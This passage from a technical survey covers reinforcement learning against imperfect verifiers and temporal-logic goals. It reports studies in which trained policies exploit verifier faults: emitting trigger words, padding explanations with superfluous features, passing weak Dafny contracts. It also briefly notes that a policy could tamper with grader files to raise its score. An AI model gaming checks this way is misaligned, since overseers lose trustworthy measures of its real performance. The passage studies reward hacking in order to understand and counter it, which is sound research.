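$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

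They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it exists because accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their share. For fixed directions it grows with $q$, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases. The first term, leakage, measures whether the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones. For example, if learning to write programs that compile helps programs with hard-coded test answers more than it helps real solutions, leakage is positive. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the bias, $q$ falls, so training can reduce accepted errors even with a faulty verifier.

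Their simulations show both outcomes. In a one-step decision task, a policy that started with $q=0.5$ became less correct throughout training. One that started at 0.3 improved and then declined, and one that started at 0.1 kept improving. They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to rewrite strings of digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose ending was right and whose beginning was wrong. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the hints to exploit the verifier's flaw, and had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples followed the hint. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often ordinary training runs end this way.

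### Why the training record cannot reveal them

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no alarm can catch accepted errors from the logs. This holds even if the logs contain everything the run generated: prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one world, and half of them are wrong in another. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so the updates are the same and the logs have the same distribution. Any alarm computed from the logs therefore goes off equally often in the two worlds.

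Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help to identify them, because the training record would be the same whichever accepted responses were wrong. So no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs. If the correct and incorrect labels were swapped, an adjustment that had suppressed errors would suppress correct answers instead. This limit also applies to the common remedy of penalising large changes to the policy, since the penalty depends only on the policy and the verifier.

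An engineer can see without a theorem that a lone colon is not a proof, but she does so using knowledge of the task that is not built into the verifier. The theorem allows every labelling of the accepted responses, and her knowledge rules out most of them. Moya and colleagues call a correctness label obtained from outside the verifier an audit. Auditing randomly chosen accepted responses gives an estimate of $q$, and therefore of the true success rate $p(1-q)$.

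Audits can also steer training. Simply lowering the probability of responses that failed an audit may also lower the probability of correct ones, because outputs share parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the component of this update that would change the acceptance probability $p$. Since $p$ is the total probability of correct outputs and accepted errors, any probability the correction takes from the errors then goes to the correct outputs. Their guarantee requires audits that cover all the errors the policy makes and a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's influence on training. Incomplete audits still worked well in the digit task, where 95.2% of test responses were correct with labels for a quarter of the accepted responses, compared with 97.2% with labels for all of them.

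### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Several studies have found that training tolerates very noisy rewards, which seems to contradict all this. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict disappears once random errors are separated from systematic ones. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the output is right. Say the verifier accepts a wrong output with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$. If $r^*$ is the correct reward and $\tilde r$ the one the verifier gives, then

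$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

Subtracting the group's mean score cancels the constant $\rho^+$, so the average update is $J$ times the one a perfect verifier would give. With a 15% rate for each kind of error, the average update points in the right direction but is only 70% as large. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 it is higher on average for wrong outputs.

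Experiments broadly agree. Gupta and Joshi report one in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives similar results for programming. The best average test score was 0.892 when each error rate was 5% and 0.869 when each was 30%, though each setting was generally run only once. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

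A policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors if they depend on something in its output, but not if they are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such output-dependent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker with deliberately added faults, and measured performance separately with the intact checker. One fault made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's account, a model that reached 85.6% when trained with the intact checker levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

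The two words tend to appear in different kinds of response. Responses that opened with "Certainly!" mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while those with "python" contained a snippet of code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by how far responses with the trigger scored above their group's average under the intact checker. Common triggers led to collapse when they went with worse answers and to a plateau when they went with better ones. Rare triggers that went with worse answers usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

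In another test, they let the checker accept answers within a fixed relative distance of the true value, on either side. The accuracy of the models trained on it levelled off below the normal result. They then halved the accepted interval, keeping only one side of the true value. This checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained on it did worse. A plausible reason is that the one-sided tolerance pushed the models towards consistent over- or underestimates.

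Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, nearly all correct responses scored 0 at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other learned to write responses that the language detector misclassified. Using the intact checker on every tenth training step largely eliminated the plateaus. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the responses usually still contained the trigger.

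Systematic faults that the policy cannot exploit usually do limited or gradual damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which weak tests for short programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points. Accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the share of programs wrongly rewarded did not grow over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys did more damage in another study they cite. Replacing a tenth of the reference answers with the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

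### Seven faults and an exact scorekeeper

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on explanations instead of sums, which have short answers that are either right or wrong. The task concerns gates, which are programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use, the user's role and earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all. For each decision, it can then list every minimal sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of features whose values fix the decision whatever the others are.

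The language model has to explain a decision by citing features. The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that appear in some minimal reason, with recall, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. It subtracts penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues damaged this verifier in seven ways, trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, and also scored every response with the exact verifier. The model scored 0.731 before training. The table gives true scores after training on gates the model had not seen, with two figures where they trained twice.

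| Verifier used in training | Its fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Does not penalise superfluous features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | Does not penalise superfluous features, by a different formula | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Scores the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy reading | Misreads whether each feature was cited, with probability 15% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
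| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Works from a copy of the gate with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model picks out the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier rewards any cited set of features that is enough to fix the decision. Citing every feature is always enough, and the models moved towards that, naming about eight features in cases where three mattered. In the first run, the final policy scored 0.940 on the held-out gates under this faulty verifier and 0.667 under the exact one. Under the outcome-only verifier, every response soon stated the right decision, so all the scores in a group were equal and 137 of the 150 updates were zero.

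The size of the scoring error does not explain the ranking in the table. The verifier with outdated rules did no measurable harm, even though its scores were far off. Late in one run that ended with a true score of 0.875, it gave its policy 0.62. Its scores were too low on average, but it put explanations in nearly the right order, and updates that compare responses within a group depend mainly on that order. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure selection error, the probability that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations. It was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, no better than chance, and 0.208 for sufficiency. At equal selection error, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

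Selection error is attractive as a test because engineers can estimate it before any training, but the estimate depends on the examples in the test set. Arunkumar and colleagues included explanations padded with superfluous features, the same trick the policies later used. A test set without padded explanations would have missed it.

They also repeated the experiment with other software, settings and models. Training against the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten repeat runs, clearly so in seven, so the direction of the effect looks solid for models of this size on this task. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

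### A sound proof checker with weak contracts

Program verifiers such as Dafny are meant to give much stronger guarantees than these damaged checkers. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used Dafny to train Qwen2.5-7B to write programs that satisfy given contracts. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the contract or switched verification off also earned 0. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

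Because of the partial credit, this average is not a success rate, and Tan warns that the rise does not by itself establish better verification ability. But partial credit can account for only a little of the average. If a fraction $v$ of the programs verified, the average is at most $v+0.1(1-v)$, so an average of 0.581 means that at least 53% of the programs met their contracts.

The larger problem was in the contracts. Tan examined the five held-out tasks whose outputs the software had logged. One described a packing problem, but its contract required only that the result be at least 0, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, but its contract included a helper function that computed the area, and the model called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because both satisfy their contracts. The first is still an accepted error, because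 it doesn't solve the packing problem. The second gives the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the model can work out an algorithm.

Tan then used ratings from another language model to discard tasks with weak, leaky or trivial contracts, which left 1,149 of 2,334. Reward on the new held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The drop from 0.581 does not measure how much of the first result came from weak contracts, because the remaining tasks were also harder and came from more sources. Five logged tasks cannot establish this either, but they do show that a policy can find weak contracts without any tampering.

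A proof about the reward code also does not protect the machine that runs it, so a policy that can alter the grader's files, memory or inputs could raise its score without improving its work.

### How small is a small error?

For a graded reward there is a sense of "almost right" that does give a guarantee. Suppose the reward used in training, $\tilde R$, is within $\delta$ of the true reward $R$ for every possible output. Let $y^*$ be the best output under $R$ and $\tilde y$ the best under $\tilde R$. Then

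$$R(\tilde y)\;\ge\;\tilde R(\tilde y)-\delta\;\ge\;\tilde R(y^*)-\delta\;\ge\;R(y^*)-2\delta.$$

Choosing the best output by the wrong reward costs at most $2\delta$ of true reward. This shortfall is called regret.

With a 0/1 verifier, the guarantee vanishes once the verifier accepts a single wrong output. On that output $\tilde R=1$ and $R=0$, so $\delta=1$ and the bound permits any loss. A small average error does not restore the guarantee. Suppose the verifier's only mistake is to accept a lone colon as an answer, and the untrained policy gives that answer once in a million times. The average error on the policy's outputs is then one in a million, but a policy that always answers with a colon is still optimal under the verifier and has a regret of 1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this possibility in its definition of reward hacking, in which a reward can correlate with the true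 one on the behaviour of a starting policy, yet optimising it can produce a policy worse than the starting one.

Always answering correctly is also optimal under that verifier, so the two policies tie and the reward does not determine which one training will reach. Xu (2025) analyses such ties in *The Policy Cliff*. If the reward changes by at most $\delta$ everywhere, the best achievable return from any action changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay discounts later rewards. The optimal policy, however, can change abruptly. If two outputs are both worth 1 and an error adds 0.001 to one of them, a policy that had chosen the other must switch completely to remain optimal.

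The switch barely lowers the reward, as the $2\delta$ bound implies, but it matters when the tied outputs differ in something the reward doesn't measure. If the faulty verifier above also gave short responses a bonus of 0.001, the lone colon might become the only optimal answer.

Xu also proves that adding a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, removes the jump. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the probabilities in any situation shift by at most $\delta/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$ in total. In the one-step example with $\alpha=0.01$, the error of 0.001 moves the favoured output from 50% to about 52.5%. However, the bonus makes the policy keep giving some probability to worse outputs, and it does little about an accepted error, where $\delta$ is 1. Xu interprets sudden changes in chatbots' style or obedience as jumps of this kind, but the theorem concerns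 exactly optimal policies, which training rarely reaches.

Could a designer choose a slightly wrong reward that is safe however strongly training optimizes it? In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe in their sense, because a choice of rooms that scores higher on it is never worse overall. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

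That safe case depends on the robot having only eight possible policies. If policies can mix their actions in any proportions, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so unless the two rewards agree on every comparison, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. For finite sets of policies, however, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their second theorem in corrected form, which says that under a mild condition, every reward has a partner that ranks the policies differently, is not constant and is still unhackable. Both results are about which pairs of policies exist, and they do not predict that training will move from the better policy to the worse one.

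### When the wrong reward raises the score

Better test results after training can be misleading evidence for a reward, though researchers often cite them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits this discovery to Shao and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse.

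When rewards are random and independent of the response, the expected value of the basic update is zero. Clipping, which limits how far each update can move a response's probability, may make it nonzero. One proposal is that clipping strengthens habits the model already had, in this case writing out its reasoning as code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the test had leaked into the model's training text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

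Whatever the cause, training on a reward that carries no information about correctness can raise a model's score a lot. Gupta and Joshi recommend that anyone who credits a gain to a verifier train with random rewards for comparison, use more than one family of models, and test on problems written after the models' training cutoff.

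## If the reward is exactly right, is a near-optimal policy good enough?

Even when the reward has no errors, training seldom finds the best policy, so engineers need to know what a near-optimal policy will do. For a 0/1 reward on single responses, the shortfall from a perfect score is the failure rate on the training distribution. Robots and software agents, however, act over many steps, and their reward is usually a sum over those steps. A policy can come close to the maximum sum and still completely fail to meet the specification.

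### Goals written in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on a whole run. Its formulas combine facts about the current situation with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control exercises: a pole on a cart must always stay up, a car must eventually reach its goal, and a pendulum must eventually swing up and stay up from then on. Requirements of the form "always avoid" are called safety specifications, and those of the form "eventually reach" are called reachability specifications.

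The theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process, with finite sets of states and actions and a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. The learner knows the states and actions but not the probabilities, and can only sample them by acting. Since each run either satisfies a formula or violates it, a policy's natural score is the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

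Standard learning algorithms need a reward at every step, so engineers translate the formula into rewards. They build an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying the formula, run it alongside the environment, and attach rewards to its transitions. The result is a reward machine, a reward function with some memory. The algorithm then maximises either the discounted sum of rewards, with discount factor $\gamma$, or the long-run average reward per step.

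Some goals need a reward that depends on past moves. Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and a car that never visits have the same long-run average reward, because a single visit doesn't change the average over an endless run. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

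### Translations that keep the optimum

Alur and colleagues call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the reward also has the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. This must hold whatever the transition probabilities are, because the designer has to fix the reward before knowing them. Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation exists from reachability to discounted reward if the translation leaves the environment unchanged.

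Their proof uses an environment with one real choice, between two actions here called "dash" and "wait". Dashing leads to the goal with probability $p_1$ and otherwise to a dead end. Waiting leads to a side room, where the system stays with probability $p_3$ at each step and otherwise moves on to the goal. If both probabilities are 1, dashing always reaches the goal and waiting never does, so a correct reward must rank dashing higher by some margin. If both are slightly below 1, waiting is certain to reach the goal eventually, while dashing sometimes fails, so waiting is better. But if $p_3$ is close enough to 1, the goal comes so late that discounting makes it nearly worthless, and the same reward still ranks dashing higher.

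For example, let the reward be 1 on reaching the goal, with $\gamma=0.99$. Dashing succeeds nine times in ten, and the side room releases the system with probability 0.001 per step. Dashing then earns about 0.89 and waiting about 0.09, so the optimal policy for this reward is to dash, even though waiting is certain to succeed eventually. A discount factor above about 0.99989 would make waiting optimal, but it would have to be even closer to 1 if the release probability were one in a million. Alur and colleagues review several published translations that work for all discount factors close enough to 1, but how close they must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know.

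Long-run average reward avoids this problem. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the system first reaches the goal. Runs that reach the goal then average 1, however long they take to get there, and all other runs average 0. A policy's average reward is therefore exactly its probability of success. A similar machine works for safety.

### Ninety-nine per cent of the best reward

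Discounted reward has a further problem even when its optimal policies are correct. Suppose a machine earns 1 for each step it completes before it first violates "always stay safe", with $\gamma=0.99$. A policy that never violates the specification earns $1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=100$, and every other policy earns less. So if a policy that never violates it exists, every optimal policy is safe.

Now take a policy that is almost always right but picks an unsafe action with probability $q=0.0001$ at each step. Its expected reward is

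$$\frac{1-q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}=\frac{0.9999}{0.010099}\approx 99.01,$$

or about 99% of the best possible. It gets through 10,000 steps without a violation with probability $0.9999^{10000}\approx 0.37$. At one step per second, that is less than three hours. In an endless run it violates "always" with certainty, so it scores 0 on the formula, where the best policy scores 1.

Very different policies can earn the same 99%:

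| Policy | Reward (best is 100) | No violation in 1,000 steps | No violation in 10,000 steps | No violation ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violates at once with probability 1%, otherwise never | 99.0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Slips with probability 0.0001 at each step | 99.0 | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Completes 459 safe steps, then always violates | 99.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward can't separate these policies because the steps after the 459th together contribute less than 1% of the total. A near-optimal reward does limit early violations. If a policy's reward falls short of the maximum by a fraction $\eta$, its probability of a violation within $H$ steps is at most $\eta/\gamma^H$. With a shortfall of 1%, that is at most 2.7% over 100 steps. By 459 steps the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

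Requiring a smaller shortfall does not guarantee that a policy will avoid late failures. A policy with a constant slip rate must earn about 99.99% of the best reward to have a 99% chance of completing 10,000 steps, but a policy that always fails right after step 917 would also earn 99.99%. Raising the discount factor makes the reward more sensitive to late failures. At 0.9999, the policy with the slip rate of 0.0001 would earn only about half of the maximum. But for any factor below 1, a low enough nonzero slip rate barely reduces the reward and still makes a violation certain eventually.

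If no policy is perfectly safe, discounting can also change which policy is best. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the logic with discounting built in. There, "always" has the value $1-\lambda^n$ on a run whose first violation comes at step $n$, which is the reward above divided by its maximum. A policy therefore scores higher the longer it delays failure. With $\lambda=0.99$, a policy whose first violation is certain to come at step 1,000 scores 0.99996, while one that fails immediately one time in ten and otherwise stays safe forever scores only 0.9.

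### Why no robust translation exists for safety

A better translation might ensure that near-optimal policies for the reward are also near-optimal for the formula. Alur and colleagues (2021) call a translation robust if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the formula, there is a tolerance $\varepsilon'>0$ on the reward such that every $\varepsilon'$-optimal policy for the reward is $\varepsilon$-optimal for the formula. The reward in the worked example is not robust, because every positive tolerance on the reward allows some positive slip rate, and every positive slip rate gives a score of 0 on "always".

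They also let the translation change the environment, for instance by adding states. The changed environment must run without knowledge of the transition probabilities, and each of its steps may use at most one step of the original. They prove that even with this freedom, no robust translation from safety to discounted reward exists.

The proof uses a small counterexample adapted from earlier work by Littman and colleagues. A system starts in a safe state and has two actions. In the original world, "stay" always keeps it there, and "leave" always ends in a violation. In an altered world, the probabilities differ by a tiny amount $\delta$. Each use of "stay" now fails with probability $\delta$, so repeating it forever is certain to end in a violation, while "leave" has a small chance of ending somewhere permanently safe. The best policy in the altered world is therefore to leave, and that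 policy has no chance of satisfying the formula in the original world.

Discounted reward does not react like this to tiny changes. If two environments have nearly the same transition probabilities, a policy that is optimal for the reward in one is nearly optimal for it in the other. Suppose, then, that a robust translation existed. It would produce the same reward in both worlds, since they have the same states, actions and labels and the translation may not use the probabilities. Take a policy that is optimal for this reward in the altered world:

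1. Since the translation is robust, the policy is also optimal for the formula in the altered world, so it leaves.
2. Since discounted reward tolerates small changes, the policy is nearly optimal for the reward in the original world.
3. Since the translation is robust, the policy is nearly optimal for the formula in the original world.

But leaving always causes a violation in the original world, which contradicts the last step. The result also holds for translations that use any fixed number of original steps for each new one. Alur and colleagues left open whether allowing an unlimited number would help, and noted that such an environment might be very slow to simulate.

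### What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

The same sensitivity limits any learning method, including those that use the formula directly without translating it. The usual guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm must return an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of samples that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. Alur and colleagues prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications and note that their proof also adapts to reachability.

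Working independently, Yang, Littman and Carbin showed that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has either satisfied or violated it for good. "Stay safe for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay safe" doesn't, because a run that has been safe so far can still fail later. "Eventually reach the goal" doesn't meet it either, because a run that hasn't reached the goal still might.

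They illustrate the problem with two environments that differ only in which action is the good one. The system starts in a waiting state. In one environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability $p$ at each step and action 2 leads to a trap with probability $p$. In the other environment the actions are swapped. Otherwise the system stays where it is. Until it leaves the waiting state, the learner has no evidence about which environment it is in. After $N$ interactions, the probability that it has seen such a departure is at most

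$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p=0.0001$ and $N=1{,}000$, this is about 9.5%. In the remaining 90.5% of cases the learner can only guess. So no algorithm can have more than about a 55% chance of finding the right action in both environments, even though the right action always reaches the goal and the wrong one never does.

More experience solves the problem for any known $p$. Yang and colleagues show that the learner needs at least $\log(2\delta)/\log(1-p)$ samples, which for a 90% chance of success is about 16,100 at $p=0.0001$ and about 1.6 million at $p=0.000001$. Since the learner doesn't know $p$, no number fixed in advance is enough. When the researchers tested existing algorithms on the two-environment example, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001.

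These theorems are about worst cases, so they don't imply that training on a temporal-logic goal will fail. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. Extra knowledge can also restore the guarantee. For example, PAC algorithms exist for cases where a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability is known. Without such knowledge, a designer can't infer from the amount of training alone that the policy is close to optimal for "always" or "eventually" goals.

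### Goals that do have guarantees

PAC algorithms exist for the two most common kinds of reward, discounted sums and sums over a fixed number of steps. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove a general condition that covers both. An objective is learnable if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two runs that agree for their first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Discounted sums meet the condition because discounting shrinks later rewards towards zero. "Always" fails it because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one of them violates the formula and scores 0 while the other scores 1.

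Discounted LTL has a PAC algorithm for the same reason. The algorithm only has to plan far enough ahead that the remaining steps can change the score by at most $\varepsilon$. For $\lambda=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 459 steps, as in the table. Discounting therefore makes "always" learnable because late violations barely affect the score.

A fixed horizon suits a designer who can state how long the system has to work. Suppose the reward is 1 if a run of 1,000 steps contains no violation and 0 otherwise. The best policy scores 1, and the policy with the slip rate of 0.0001 scores about 0.905. The difference of 0.095 is its probability of a violation, so an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy meets this specification with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whenever a perfectly safe policy exists. Near-optimality is then a useful guarantee if the designer chooses $\varepsilon$ to match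 the acceptable risk and someone restarts or checks the system after 1,000 steps. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial by the researchers who developed the 2021 framework, likewise covers both fundamental limits for endless runs and practical methods for finite ones.

### Average rewards and learning in the limit

In 2024, Le and colleagues answered two questions that Alur and colleagues had left open. For one of them, they showed that every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation to average rewards if the reward machine can record which transitions the system has made so far. The machine uses this record to determine which closed loops of behaviour would satisfy the formula if repeated forever. It gives a reward of 1 for each step while the system follows one of the loops the machine has selected and 0 otherwise,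 and it updates its selection whenever the system makes a transition for the first time.

This translation also preserves near-optimality. Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and that the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best therefore satisfies the formula with a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This is consistent with the impossibility result for robust translations, which concerns rewards that tolerate small changes in the transition probabilities. Average reward is as sensitive to those changes as safety is, so it has no PAC algorithm either.

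The other open question was whether any algorithm converges to an optimal policy for every LTL formula, given unlimited time. Le and colleagues construct one that solves a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, the discount factor is $1-1/k$, the target accuracy is $1/k$ and the allowed failure probability is $1/k^2$. These failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal, but nobody can calculate in advance which round that will be.

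Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, explain when such an algorithm reaches the optimum. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so there is a gap between the best value these policies achieve and the next best. Any such policy that is closer to the optimum than this gap must be exactly optimal. In stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that no nonzero transition probability is below $1/2^k$ and aims for accuracy $1/2^k$. Eventually the assumption is true and the accuracy is finer than the gap.

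For an environment with ten states, two actions and transition probabilities in tenths, their formula guarantees a gap of at least about $10^{-58}$, and the algorithm would not reach that accuracy until stage 193. In practice, the policy's success rate typically settled by stage 2 on nine standard test problems. On one of them, a puzzle about philosophers who share forks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best achievable success rate began to converge only around stage 16. The algorithm had found an optimal policy long before its bounds were tight enough to show that the policy was close to optimal.

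The newest method, from Chang and Bansal's *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), is simpler to implement. It adapts Q-learning, a classic method that keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. The adapted version removes the discount factor, fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of every other final state at 0, and after each step moves the current estimate towards the best estimate at the next state. The usual proof of convergence relies on discounting, so Chang and Bansal use an argument based on the expected time until a run ends. With probability 1, the table converges to the true probabilities of success. On standard benchmarks, one version needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method, which had to estimate every transition probability.

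### Premises that large neural policies do not meet

Chang and Bansal's theorem requires a finite table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and no part of the environment may let the learner postpone the end of a run forever. They note that a standard construction removes such regions by merging each into a single state. Le and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions, and a learner that fully observes the state.

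Robots with cameras and joint angles have continuous states, so no finite table can describe them exactly. A language model has finitely many states, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible texts of just ten tokens. A large network computes its outputs for all states from shared parameters instead of storing a separate estimate for each state, so an update that improves its behaviour in one state can worsen it in another. The convergence proofs for tables do not cover this.

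Language models do avoid the problem of endless runs. A response has a maximum length, so any specification for it is decided within a fixed number of steps, and the impossibility theorems for "always" and "eventually" don't apply. The available guarantees are too weak to help, however. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a worst-case lower bound on the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in a given class. It is of the order of

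$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\;|\Pi|,\;|\mathcal X|A\}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class and $|\mathcal X|$ the number of states. For responses of 1,000 tokens from the same vocabulary, $A^H$ is $10^{5000}$, and the other two quantities are also astronomically large. Real tasks are clearly much easier than this worst case, since language models improve after training on tens of thousands of prompts. But a guarantee would need a precise assumption about what makes them easier, such as how the network generalises from one prompt to another, and a proof that the reward is correct doesn't supply one.

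The requirement to try everything infinitely often is also not met, since a language model may never sample some correct solutions. Training also ends when the budget runs out, however far the policy is from optimal. Convergence in the limit allows a policy to be arbitrarily bad at any finite time, so it gives no guarantee about the policy that engineers deploy.

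## Why does training on an exact reward fall short?

The theory of near-optimal policies applies if training gets close to the best possible reward. Whether a real training run gets close depends on how each update turns scores into changes to the policy. Even when every score is correct, many of these updates are tiny and some are exactly zero.

### From scores to updates

For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is the sum over all responses of probability times reward:

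$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect only the probabilities. Substituting $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it from a sample. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$. A well-chosen $b$, such as the mean score of a group of responses, makes the estimate less noisy.

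The best-known version for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round works like this:

1. The current policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt, and the verifier scores them.
2. The program turns each score into an advantage. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, write it as $A_i=(R_i-\bar R)/(\sigma_R+\epsilon)$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
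3. For token $t$ of response $i$, the program computes the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ of the token's probability under the parameters it is adjusting to its probability when the policy wrote it.
4. The program adjusts $\theta$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-c,1+c)\,A_i\bigr),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response and "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-c$ and $1+c$.

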